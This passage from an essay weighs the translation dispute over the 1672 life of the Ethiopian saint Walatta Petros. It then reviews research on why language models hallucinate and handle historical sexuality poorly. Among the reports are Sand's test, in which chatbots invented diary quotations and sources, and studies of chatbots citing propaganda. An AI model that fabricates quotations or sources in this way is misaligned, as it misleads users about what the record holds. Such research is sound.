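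The difference between nine and ten hardly matters, because these manuscripts are not independent sources. Belcher describes the other eight as copies of the first, which she takes to be the one Galawdewos wrote. If she is right, that manuscript shows which word he used. The translators disagree about how the other word got into the text. Kleiner thinks copyists cleaned up a scandalous passage, while Belcher has suggested that a scribe did not recognize a verb form and "corrected" it.

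A reader of the English translation will conclude that the saint caught young nuns doing something erotic. If the sentence instead says that they were leading each other around, the reader will conclude that she caught them playing and that her convent was very strict about play. Neither version can be guessed from the other, although the English edition sets out the variants in a long footnote.

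Belcher says the Amharic translation follows the late reading, but that can explain only part of why many Ethiopians find no lust in the passage. In 2019, at a monastery on Lake Tana, Woldeyes bought a copy that prints the Ge'ez and the Amharic side by side. The Ge'ez has *yǝtmarrǝʿa*, the word for lust, but in the Amharic the women are playing and pushing each other. The publisher may have printed an older Amharic translation next to a better Ge'ez text. Even so, monks who know Ge'ez can see the disputed word in that edition and apparently find nothing wrong with the Amharic, so they and Kleiner disagree about what the word means.

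### The case against the translation

Woldeyes is an Ethiopian scholar at Curtin University in Australia. At sixteen he entered a monastery a few kilometres from the saint's, but he left before taking vows. He first charges Belcher with incompetence, writing that she does not know Ge'ez and relied on Kleiner, whose doctorate in Ethiopian studies is from Hamburg. In Ethiopia a student spends at least five years in a school of poetry to understand the language and another seven in a school of interpretation. Church scholars accept someone as an authority on such texts only after this training. Woldeyes does not claim to be such an authority, and he had traditionally trained scholars check all the Ge'ez he quoted.

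SBS's *OPEN LETTER TO PRINCETON UNIVERSITY* repeats the charge that Belcher doesn't know Ge'ez, but Kittredge Cherry, who writes about LGBTQ saints, reports that Belcher learned it for the project. Kleiner describes himself as "essentially responsible" for translating from the Ge'ez, with Belcher refining his English. His description is closer to Woldeyes's account, and it makes Belcher's knowledge of Ge'ez less important than Kleiner's, since he had to get the word right.

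Woldeyes also criticises the way Belcher chose her experts, and this criticism is harder to answer. She had shown the passage to several older Ethiopian scholars, who all said the nuns were following each other in a game. She set their answer aside because a game of tag "hardly seemed to warrant a deadly disease". She then accepted the opinion of a younger man, a former monk who had left the church. He had said at once that the passage was about same-sex desire. To Woldeyes, this looks like asking experts until one gives the answer she wanted. Belcher's web page calls the man "an Ethiopian monk" and does not mention that he had left.

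The older scholars Belcher asked may have been right about the text she showed them, though. It was a printed edition that apparently had *yǝtmarrǝḥa*, the word for leading, and according to her page the earlier editions followed a single badly copied manuscript. If so, their answer is good evidence about that word but almost none about the word in the oldest manuscripts.

The Ge'ez–Amharic dictionary Woldeyes uses lists several meanings for forms similar to the older word, including a wedding, a gathering place and "to behave adulterously". The scholars he consulted about the word explained that Ge'ez writers often call a sin by the name of a worse one, so that gossips "eat human flesh" and people who love money commit adultery. The New Testament letter of James also calls friendship with the world adultery. Ethiopian nuns and monks are ritually dead to the world, and the church is the bride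 of Christ, so a novice who romps about in the courtyard is being unfaithful to Christ. The scholars added that the women were in full view of anyone in the monastery, an odd setting for a sexual encounter.

Woldeyes then points to the copy he bought at the lake. The Ethiopian church does not accept same-sex relationships, yet one of its monasteries prints the text with the disputed word in it and sells copies to visitors. The monastery would be unlikely to do that if its monks thought the word was indecent.

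Woldeyes's most serious charge is that the translation makes a Black African saint and her nuns look lustful and violent, which is an old colonial stereotype. He finds the same tendency elsewhere in the book, where the translators chose "companion", "kiss", "flirt" and "curviness" over plainer words. The pattern is more troubling than any single word, because careless mistakes would also sometimes make the text less erotic. He also objects to an American scholar overruling the people who have preserved and studied the book for centuries, and calls the result "epistemic racism".

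Not all the criticism of Belcher comes from hostility to gay people. Debele, an Ethiopian scholar of queer history, also criticises her in *The Politics of "Queer Reading" an Ethiopian Saint* (2022). Debele argues that Belcher's interpretation cuts the saint off from her own time and place and turns her into a modern subject. She does not dispute the translation or the possibility of reading same-sex intimacy in the book.

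### The translator's reply

Kleiner is defending his own work, but his best evidence, August Dillmann's Ge'ez–Latin dictionary of 1865, is much older than the dispute. It defines the verb behind *yǝtmarrǝʿa* as to revel, to be debauched and to enjoy sexual pleasure. Two of the four quotations Dillmann gives from Ge'ez texts are about same-sex acts. One, from a church canon, concerns a woman who is lustful with another woman, and the other also mentions a man who is lustful with a man.

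Kleiner suggests that Ge'ez writers may have preferred this verb for same-sex acts, and Belcher's page calls that probable. Two quotations out of four are not enough to show it. Both also name the second woman, which would have been unnecessary if the verb alone made clear that the act was between women. The verb seems to mean lust in general. We know the young women at the gate were with other women because the rest of the sentence is grammatically feminine.

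On the literal meaning, the two sides are closer than they sound. Woldeyes's own dictionary includes "to behave adulterously", and that is the sense his scholars use for their metaphor. What divides them is whether Galawdewos meant it literally. Kleiner argues that a sentence which makes sense literally needs no metaphor unless someone can produce evidence for one, and that Woldeyes offers only the opinions of present-day scholars whom he does not name. (Belcher's page likewise cites "many scholars" who approve of the translation and names none of them.)

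Present-day opinion can mislead, as Kleiner shows with another word. When Walatta Petros first meets Eheta Kristos, the nun who became her closest companion, the translation has them exchange "the kiss of greeting". Woldeyes objects that the Ge'ez verb means to greet someone by bowing the head, as worshippers do today when the deacon uses it in church. But the Ge'ez New Testament uses a noun from the same root for the "holy kiss" of Paul's letters, and an ancient Ge'ez church order uses the verb for a kiss "on the mouth". The meaning has evidently narrowed since then. The same may have happened to *yǝtmarrǝʿa*. If so, the monks who sell the book are sincere, but their reading is a poor guide to what the word meant in 1672.

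One of Kleiner's weaker arguments is that girlish play could not conceivably have driven the saint to such rage. She was severe about many things. Woldeyes mentions a woman who fell ill through the saint's prayers for wanting to go home to her relatives. If Walatta Petros reacted like that to homesickness, we can infer little from her anger at the gate about what she had seen.

The Ge'ez verb that Kleiner translates as "pressing against each other" can mean either pressing or pushing. He also admits that he chose "pressing" partly because he had already decided that the next verb was erotic. Readers of the English therefore see two signs of desire where the Ge'ez has one.

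Woldeyes sees a pattern in these word choices, but some are better supported than others. "Flirt" is well supported, since dictionaries give the Ge'ez verb senses that include idle and wanton talk. The saint also compares the offenders to a biblical couple whom a priest killed for a forbidden sexual relationship. "Curviness" is more doubtful, because the Ge'ez word literally means thickness or stoutness. Woldeyes thinks the saint was angry with a nun who ate too much, while Kleiner thinks the nun was vain about her figure. Kleiner and Belcher put the literal meaning in a footnote, as they often did, which suggests they weren't trying to deceive readers. They may still have leaned towards erotic readings without intending to.

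"Being lustful with each other" is probably the right translation, since the oldest manuscripts, Dillmann's quotations and even Woldeyes's dictionary support it. The metaphorical reading remains possible and deserves a mention because it comes from a living tradition of scholarship on such texts. The charge of colonial sexualisation cannot settle what a Ge'ez verb meant in 1672, but it is a good reason to look closely at the further claims Belcher based on the translation, several of which her co-translator does not share.

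### Five separate claims

Popular accounts tend to combine these further claims. Colorlines, citing The Guardian, reported that several nuns "including her" were involved in same-sex romantic relationships. That conflates the saint's own friendship with the behaviour of the young women at the gate, whom she condemned. Cherry is more careful about the saint but says the passage "was censored until 2015", although most of the known manuscripts contain it and Belcher herself has attributed the variants to a misunderstanding.

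| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The text describes desire among young nuns | Good, though some Ethiopian scholars read the word as a metaphor |
| Walatta Petros felt such desire herself | Very weak |
| She and Eheta Kristos were life partners | Strong for a lifelong bond, weak for a romantic one |
| They had sex | None, and Belcher thinks it unlikely |
| She was a lesbian | Very weak, since it depends on the claim about her own desire |

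The first claim is about the text. Whether the young women felt desire is a separate question, because the story passed from Walatta Petros to a priest and through decades of retelling before Galawdewos wrote it down. He admired her and had little reason to invent a scandal in her convent, but he was writing a saint's life and needed sins for her to fight.

The main evidence that Walatta Petros herself felt desire is the phrase "my heart caught fire". The former monk read it as an example of "wax and gold", an Ethiopian art of hiding one meaning (the gold) beneath another (the wax). He took her anger as the wax and her desire as the gold. Belcher took up his idea and added that all saints struggle with temptation. Woldeyes replies that nobody reads sexual meanings into holy books in this way. He also points out that the Ge'ez Gospel of Luke uses the same expression for the disciples whose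 hearts burned while Jesus talked to them.

Kleiner, who translated the phrase, believes that she was only enraged. It never occurred to him that anyone would read it as arousal, and he regrets not having suggested "caught fire [with anger]". An abbess who felt only anger could have said the same thing, so the phrase is very weak evidence of desire. Belcher presents the sexual reading as speculation on her web page, but her 2016 article went further in at least one passage, which Woldeyes quotes: "She suddenly knew herself as a woman who wanted women."

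There is more evidence for the claim about a partnership. According to the biography, love entered both women's hearts when they first saw each other. They then lived "in mutual love, like soul and body" and parted only in death. On her deathbed Walatta Petros said three times that Eheta Kristos would be disconsolate without her. *Same-Sex intimacies in the early African text Gädlä Wälättä P̣eṭros (1672)* calls this a "life-long partnership". Belcher also finds the biography's language similar to that of marriage. The priest who brought the two together had told Walatta Petros that it was not good for her to live alone, which is close to what God says of Adam before creating Eve. The Ethiopian wedding service includes that verse twice, along with a prayer asking God to make the couple one in body and soul.

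Most of these phrases fit a friendship between nuns just as well. The biography also describes the whole community embracing "like soul and body", brother with brother and sister with sister. It compares the two women to the Virgin Mary and Salome, whom the translators' footnote identifies as Mary's sister. Another nun, Walatta Pawlos, lived with them for a time. Debele says in *Q&A* (Elshafei, Graham and colleagues, 2023) that the saint never liked to be alone and always had someone with her, not necessarily a servant or a partner. The meaning of the kiss of greeting is also disputed. Belcher argued that it hinted at physical attraction because Ethiopians would not normally kiss a stranger. Woldeyes says that they do kiss strangers, and Kleiner, who defends the word "kiss", insists that it had no erotic dimension.

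The evidence of a particular attachment is still good. The biography describes Eheta Kristos's first meeting with Walatta Petros and their farewell, and Eheta Kristos succeeded her as head of the community. Whether "life partners" is fair depends on what the term means. Belcher defines it as two women who support each other through life as if they were married, with or without sex. The support is well documented, but the comparison to marriage is Belcher's interpretation.

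Nobody has produced evidence that the two women had sex. Belcher thinks it unlikely because both were committed to celibacy and to denying themselves every bodily pleasure, and she complains that critics have accused her of saying the opposite. Their accusation has some basis in her article. In another passage that Woldeyes quotes, she considers what the saint would have thought if she had been "kissing, caressing, and pressing against" Eheta Kristos. The passage is hypothetical and doesn't describe sex, but it goes further than the summary on the web page, which is one reason to treat the page as one side's account.

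Belcher also writes on the page that there are no "lesbians" in the book, although there are "women-desiring women". Historians disagree about using modern labels for people of the past, but even a historian who accepts them would need some evidence that Walatta Petros desired women, and there is hardly any. The biography records and celebrates her sexual identity as a celibate.

### An answer to a user

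Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Was Walatta Petros a lesbian?" A good answer of about 120 words might be:

There is little evidence that Walatta Petros was a lesbian, but her 1672 biography describes a lifelong bond with another nun, Eheta Kristos. The two lived "in mutual love, like soul and body". Wendy Belcher, who co-translated the book, calls them life partners but thinks it unlikely that they had sex. Yirga Gelaw Woldeyes, an Ethiopian scholar, sees a spiritual friendship. In another passage, Walatta Petros is angry to see young women in her community "being lustful with each other". The oldest manuscripts support that translation, although some Ethiopian church scholars take the word as a metaphor for worldliness. Belcher has also suggested that Walatta Petros felt desire herself. Her co-translator, Michael Kleiner, rejects this suggestion, which rests mainly on one phrase.

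The first sentence answers the user's question. "Little evidence" is better than "no evidence" because one scholar has made an argument from the text, and better than "no" because the biography does not rule out feelings it doesn't mention. The sentence also mentions Eheta Kristos, because a bare denial would hide the relationship that probably prompted the question. The date shows that the biography was written in the seventeenth century, about thirty years after the saint's death.

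The short quotation lets the user see what the claim of a partnership is based on. The answer attributes "life partners" to Belcher because it is her interpretation, and gives her view about sex immediately afterward, since many people will assume that partners had sex. Her view on this carries extra weight because she is the scholar who argues most strongly for a partnership. The answer also presents Woldeyes as a scholar with his own reading, as mentioning only "backlash in Ethiopia" would suggest that the critics had no arguments.

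The answer describes the young women in a separate passage so that nobody mistakes their behaviour for the saint's, and it mentions the saint's anger for the same reason. It calls them "young women in her community" because Woldeyes's objection to "young nuns" has some merit. Kleiner himself gives "female novice nuns" as an alternative in the earlier web version of his reply, *Considered Translations Reconsidered*. The answer puts the manuscripts before the metaphor because they are stronger evidence. It omits the number of manuscripts because a user might mistake nine copies for nine independent witnesses.

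The suggestion that the saint felt desire comes last because it has the least support. If an assistant left it out, a user who had already seen it online would not learn from the assistant how weak it is. Kleiner's disagreement is especially informative because he worked on the same translation and has reason to defend the book.

The answer leaves out the variant with the word for leading, which matters mainly to someone comparing translations. It also leaves out the charge of colonialism, which would take several sentences to state fairly and would not change the answer to this question. If the user then asks why the book is controversial, the assistant should begin with that charge.

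## Why do language models get these claims wrong?

The sample answer about Walatta Petros depends on details that few web pages are likely to contain, such as Michael Kleiner's disagreement with his co-translator. Language models are unreliable on details like these, partly for a statistical reason. Developers first train a model to predict the text of an enormous collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to answer questions and follow instructions.

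*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a base model which predicts text well must invent some facts, or hallucinate, even if everything in its training text was true. The proof concerns facts that don't follow from any rule. One of the paper's examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A good predictor must give some probability to lunches that its training text never mentioned, because the next document may well describe one. When the model writes text, it will therefore sometimes describe such lunches, almost none of which took place.

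The names of the friars in John Rykener's confession are arbitrary in the same way, unlike the fact that 572 is less than 120,523, which a model can get right by learning how numbers work.

### Writing and judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The proof compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used as a judge, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. The judge accepts statements whose probability is above a threshold and rejects the rest.

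To test the judge, mix equal numbers of true and false statements. The true ones appear as often as they do in the training text, and the false ones are random. The two error rates are then related like this:

writing errors ≥ 2 × judging errors − V/E − δ

- **Writing errors** are the share of the model's own output that is false.
- **Judging errors** are the share of the mixed statements that the judge gets wrong, with the threshold at 1/E.
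- **V/E** is the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of wrong ones. It is tiny for most questions about names and dates.
- **δ** is a calibration gap. It compares how much of the model's output lies above the threshold with how much of the training text does.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of the birthday questions put to a model are about people whose birthday never appeared in its training text. The model can do no better for those people than give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. True statements about these people make up 20% of the true half of the test, so the judge is wrong on 10% of the whole test.

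Twice 10% is 20%. Each question has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, which subtracts about half a percentage point. If the model knows all the other birthdays, δ is zero, so by the inequality the model must be wrong at least 19.5% of the time when it answers. Its actual error rate will be about 19.9%, because it occasionally guesses the right date.

The model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" about all of those people. But its training text gave dates for such people, so 20% of its output would be a confident "I don't know" that doesn't match the training text. δ would then be 20%, and the inequality would no longer require any errors. Pretraining works against this solution. When δ is large, a model can predict text better by scaling all its high probabilities up or down, so training tends to shrink δ.

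### Facts that appear once

The singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in a model's training text, gives an estimate of how many facts are missing from that text. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 out of 1,000 birthday notices are about people who appear in no other notice, roughly 20% of the next notices will probably be about someone new.

So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The wrong birthdays need not be the ones that appeared once, since the model may have memorised those. The errors in the proof come from people who never appeared in the text.

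The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate, one of which shrinks as the amount of training text grows. That correction is about half a percentage point with a billion training examples but about 90 percentage points with 10,000, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about a subject as small as medieval trials for sodomy. The same mechanism presumably operates there, but the theorem doesn't establish how often.

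The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each question has one right answer, and that knowing one answer doesn't help with another. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the text, or several ways of wording the same fact, would make things worse. The last assumption fits historical facts less well, since someone who knows when a mayor of London held office can rule out most dates for a hearing before him.

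The singleton rate explains a made-up detail of Rykener's confession better than it explains a made-up book or article about Rykener. Authors, libraries and publishers all list a publication, so it usually appears many times, and the singleton rate should be low. Models have often invented references anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

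### What post-training can change

The theorem applies to base models, but the assistants people use have also been through post-training. Kalai and colleagues (2025) describe a program that would never hallucinate. It uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain.

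Post-training has made models better at this and has reduced some common misconceptions that base models copy from their training text. It also tends to make their probabilities less calibrated, as we would expect from the inequality. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers, and noticeably less calibrated afterwards.

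The improvement is incomplete. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such guessing persists partly because most tests of models give no credit for "I don't know".

### How the theory has fared in experiments

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on how singletons relate to invention. They trained very simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false records didn't reach 100% because the models were also less well calibrated when more of the records were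 rare, and the theorem allows poorly calibrated models to produce fewer false records.

Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models on invented biographies. With one of them, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut false output by about 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about those biographies, so it wrote fewer doubtful ones. Repetition worked less well in the other models. In two models of the GPT-2 family, late repetition increased false output, while early repetition cut it by only 8–10%. They also warn that a model may produce the repeated facts too readily.

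Collecting more text would not solve the problem by itself. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that produces statements absent from its training text will very probably produce false ones, however much text it was trained on and whether or not it is calibrated.

Both proofs treat every statement missing from the training text as equally likely to be true, which historians would not do. If a medieval merchant's private life is unrecorded, he is still much more likely to have married than to have sailed to Peru. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, dropped this assumption and trained two models to propose chemical formulas. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. With a higher share, the models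 more often named real materials that entered a database only after the models' original training data ended. On unseen materials from the same period as the training examples, one of the models produced more correct formulas with a higher share, but also more false ones.

A model that goes beyond its training text can therefore guess better than chance. For example, it may often be right that a medieval merchant had a wife. But the user cannot distinguish that guess from something the model learned from a record, and the guess adds no evidence about the merchant.

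In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured how often a fact has to appear before a model learns it. They scattered biographies of 20,000 invented people through ordinary web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times, and trained small models on the mixture. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% at roughly 10 appearances to 80% at roughly 100. Models trained with less precise 4-bit arithmetic needed about 1.5 times as many appearances, although they were only about 2% worse at predicting web text overall. A developer who checked only that overall score could miss the loss of rare facts.

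Commercial assistants have far more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) than the roughly 40 million in Lu and Zhang's main models, so the figures of 8 and 100 don't apply to them. They probably do learn things in the same order, which matters for history because a claim usually appears on more pages than the reasons for doubting it. Many news reports repeated the claim that Elagabalus was transgender, but fewer probably mentioned Cassius Dio's motive for discrediting the emperor. A model may therefore learn the claim well but the motive poorly or not at all.

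### When repetition looks like evidence

These results all require a distinction between true and false statements. Das and Srivastava state explicitly that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, truth means only belonging to the source of the training text. If a model learns from Wikipedia, everything in Wikipedia counts as a fact. The 2025 extension separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains no errors. In both versions, a model that repeats a widespread conjecture as fact does not count as hallucinating.

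Suppose that 1,000 web pages repeat the story from the hypothetical chronicle, which raised the chance that the duke had a male lover from 10% to 25%. Of these pages, 900 state the story as plain fact and 100 express some doubt. A base model that matches its training text will state the story as plain fact about 90% of the time. This makes it well calibrated to what people write about the duke, but the chance that he had a male lover is still 25%, because all 1,000 pages got the story from the same chronicle. Another 9,000 pages repeating it as plain fact would raise the model's rate to 99% without changing the historian's estimate of 25%.

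A real model is more complicated than this. It may learn to give more weight to scholarly writing than to gossip, and post-training may teach it to hedge. Kalai and colleagues list copied errors as a separate cause of false output but don't analyse them mathematically. They note that post-training has reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. These are probably easier to correct than a historical conjecture, because many reliable pages state that they are false. A careful historian can't state that Elagabalus did not ask to be called "lady", only that the sole witness had a motive to lie. A model could easily learn that as one more fact about the emperor without giving the claim any less weight.

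That is an inference from how training works. Nobody seems to have tested it directly by varying how often a historical conjecture appears in training text while keeping the evidence for the conjecture the same.

Checking whether a model gives the same answer twice is a common way to catch hallucinations, but it would probably miss a copied conjecture. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. For OpenAI's GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%, while correct answers fell only from 49% to 42%. The check works because guesses vary, as DeepSeek's three birthdays did. A model trained on 1,000 copies of the duke's story will give the same answer both times, so the check won't flag it.

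How often a claim appears and how good the evidence for it is can thus lead to quite different errors:

| | Often repeated | Rarely mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Anne Lister loved women: probably a correct answer | John Fressh was the mayor who questioned Rykener: a guess or an abstention |
| Thin evidence | Elagabalus was a transgender woman: probably an overstatement | The clerks invented Rykener's case to mock Richard II: probably left out or garbled |

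The entries are predictions, and post-training or a web search could change any of them. They suggest that reducing hallucinations will mostly help with the right-hand column, so an assistant that stopped inventing mayors could still be too sure about Elagabalus.

### A diary that is not online

An informal test by Jordan Sand, who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, shows what can happen when the evidence is missing from the training text. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026), Sand describes giving his students a paragraph about the 1944 Battle of Saipan from the diary of a 16-year-old Japanese schoolgirl, whom he calls Setsuko S. He translated it himself from an edition that her family printed privately in 2019, and it is not online.

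A strange misquotation in a student's paper made Sand wonder whether a chatbot had got hold of his translation. He asked Google's Gemini Pro, ChatGPT and DeepSeek what Setsuko S. said in her diary about Saipan. Gemini answered that she was a typist for a company in Saipan and that her diary began "Now begins our cave life". Those words come from the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier, which popular accounts of the battle often quote. ChatGPT quoted several lines she never wrote. When Sand asked for sources, Gemini and ChatGPT both invented more. DeepSeek correctly answered that there were no "widely known public records or verifiable historical sources" for the diary.

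The real Setsuko was a schoolgirl in the Japanese countryside who worked in an aircraft factory and was never in Saipan. She wrote the entry from a newspaper report more than a month after the battle, and ended it by hoping to be as strong as the Japanese women who had killed themselves there. Gemini got her location and job wrong, and described a diarist who moved from pride and duty to "profound disillusionment", which is nearly the opposite of her state of mind.

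This was one question put to three systems, and Sand hesitates to generalise from it. It doesn't show that DeepSeek is the most honest of the three, since an earlier DeepSeek model made up Kalai's birthday. But DeepSeek's answer counts against Sand's conclusion that "creative hallucination" is fundamental to how chatbots are designed, because it shows that a chatbot can abstain on this kind of question.

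Sand explains more persuasively why the chatbots invented what they did. In his question, he mentioned a Japanese woman, a diary and Saipan, but he didn't mention the battle or say that she had been on the island. Most English writing that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle, so the chatbots put her in it. He calls this a "lowest common denominator" problem, in which popular sources crowd out unusual voices.

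An assistant could also fill a gap about a person's sexuality with whatever is typical. If a user asked about an unpublished diary by an obscure married woman of Mariana Belcombe's time, an assistant doing this would probably describe her feelings for her husband.

### The pull towards the expected identity

Repetition can make a model too ready to call Elagabalus transgender, but for most historical people a model is probably biased the other way, toward assuming they were heterosexual. Writers seldom state that someone was heterosexual. They mention a wife and children and let the reader assume it. Linguists call this kind of default category "unmarked". For example, a "wedding" is assumed to be between a man and a woman unless someone adds "same-sex". A model that learns from this text sees many examples of the assumption and few of anyone questioning it.

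Older books strengthen the tendency to assume that historical people were straight. A model trained on A. H. Thomas's summary of Rykener's case, or on the 1623 edition of Michelangelo's poems, learns from an altered record that doesn't show what was left out. The model is then like a biographer who makes this assumption about every subject, except that nobody can find out by asking it which books the assumption came from.

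Whether an assistant is more likely to overstate a claim or erase a possibility probably depends on how much people have written about the person's sexuality or gender. Thousands of pages discuss Elagabalus's gender, so an assistant may overstate the claim. If the only record of a medieval woman is her name and her husband's, the assistant is more likely to erase a possibility that the evidence leaves open. Researchers have studied how models treat queer identities, but not this question.

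*QueerGen* (Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink, 2026) tested whether mentioning a person's gender or sexuality changes how a model finishes a sentence. The researchers combined ten neutral words for people, such as "cousin" and "neighbor", with ten unfinished sentences, such as "The cousin dreams of being a", to make 100 prompts with no stated identity. They then added each of 30 labels to every prompt, which brought the total to 3,100. Twenty labels were queer, such as "lesbian" or "nonbinary", and ten were not, such as "heterosexual" or "cisgender". Fourteen models completed each prompt with one word. The researchers used automatic tools to score the results for positive or negative feeling, social respect and toxicity, and also measured how varied the words were.

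The results differed by type of model. BERT and RoBERTa, older models that fill in blanks, generally treated people with queer labels worst, using the most negative words for them and tending to produce more toxic sentences about them. The differences were milder and less consistent in newer open models such as Llama 3. The commercial models, versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were more even-handed in sentiment and respect, and tended to produce their most toxic sentences about people with no label. In 11 of the 14 models, the most respectful completions were about people with no label. Only GPT-4o Mini used its most positive words for people with queer labels.

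*QueerGen* is therefore good evidence that a label can change the tone of what a model writes, and that the change varies between models, though none of the 14 models tested is current. It is weaker evidence of a general bias against queer people, and the researchers acknowledge that differences in prompt wording may explain some of the results. They also found that a model's second to fifth word choices were often less biased than its first.

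The experiment also doesn't test whether a model assumes someone is straight, which is the question that matters most for historical people. The paper opens with a cousin who dreams of being a bride, and asks whether the reader pictured a heterosexual woman. But its scores measure how favourably a model describes the cousin, and a model could describe her kindly while assuming she was straight.

In *Safe but scripted*, Lai (2026) studied whole stories instead of single words. Lai gave four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3) ten prompts about everyday romance, each in versions for two men, two women, and a man and a woman, which produced 120 stories. Lai found no open bias, including no tendency to downgrade a relationship, but the stories followed different scripts depending on the couple. Two women found an "Emotional Haven" in each other, two men were "Future Builders",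 and a man and a woman followed a traditional "Default Template".

These models did not downgrade same-sex couples, which is encouraging because biographies have often erased such couples that way. But the prompts had already stated who the couple were. With Walatta Petros and Eheta Kristos, an assistant has to infer the relationship from phrases like "soul and body", and it could turn them into good friends at that point, before it writes any story. The scripts also suggest that an assistant that has accepted two historical women as partners may make the opposite mistake, filling in their life together from the "Emotional Haven" script and inventing tenderness that no source records.

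Lai's study examined 120 pieces of fiction, and *QueerGen* tested single words about imaginary people. Neither study tested claims about real people or gave a model historical evidence to weigh.

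## Does searching for sources solve the problem?

Searching solves part of the problem. An assistant that never learned who questioned John Rykener can find the court roll online, read the name John Fressh and give the user a link to check. But finding more pages about a claim doesn't add witnesses to it. And if the key source isn't online, like the schoolgirl's diary whose contents two chatbots invented, a search can't find it.

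The benefit also depends on the material available to search. In ProHist-Bench, the Chinese examination benchmark from *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, historians with reference books averaged 60.67 points, about twice as many as those working from memory. The researchers also gave the models passages from Chinese Wikipedia, which helped only some of them. OpenAI's o3 rose from 14.7 points to 20.3, but Gemini 3 Pro stayed just under 27. Gemini's score fell from 27.4 with ten passages to 25.5 with a hundred. The researchers attribute these results to a shortage of good material about early history in the collections that such systems search.

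The best models were competitive with the historians on reasoning questions. On explaining terms and answering factual questions, where a reference book helps most, they were far behind the historians who had books. They also did worse on the Liao and Jin dynasties, which left fewer texts. ProHist-Bench excludes highly contested questions, so a question about Rykener's identity would probably be harder than those it includes.

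### Data voids

A data void is a topic on which little reliable text exists, so a search returns whatever unreliable text there is. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, used this idea to explain why chatbots sometimes cite Russian propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, had reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard suggested that the network was flooding the web to influence the chatbots.

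On 22 April 2025 the researchers put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned false claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five closely followed obscure details in Pravda stories. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Fourteen of the 34 answers citing Pravda were responses to NewsGuard's prompts, and the other 20 were responses to the prompts based on obscure details.

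The chatbots therefore cited Pravda mainly where hardly anyone else had written on the subject. That supports the data-void explanation, but it doesn't rule out manipulation as clearly as the researchers suggest. Someone who makes up an obscure story is the only person writing about it, so they create a data void and fill it at the same time. The researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately.

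The study was small, and the chatbots it tested are now old, but the mechanism fits historical claims well. Suppose a blogger proposes that an obscure abbess loved another nun. The post may be the top search result for years, because the few historians who could assess the idea have never seen it or have replied only in a printed journal. An assistant might then present the post as one side of a scholarly debate. In about a third of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing the claim, the chatbots similarly listed its sites among "conflicting reports".

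One good page can sometimes fill a gap in the sources within days. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims just before it published its own articles on them, and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months but doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. Every model that had mistaken a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window for a real one got it right after the article was published.

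Other corrections were less complete. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to correct themselves about an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models kept calling it real. Grok withdrew a remark it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor.

Google objected that Full Fact had tested out-of-date models through a developer channel, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience. Google also reported that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran that check after Full Fact contacted it, presumably with the articles already online, so the result doesn't show how the website would have answered earlier.

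Somebody still has to write the correcting page. Fact-checkers do this for the week's news, but nobody does it routinely for medieval abbesses.

### Links that do not support the sentence

Even when a good page exists, an assistant may cite it for something it doesn't contain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes this failure from citing a source that doesn't exist. The mismatch is harder to notice than a dead link, because a respectable article on Anne Lister looks like proof to anyone who doesn't read it.

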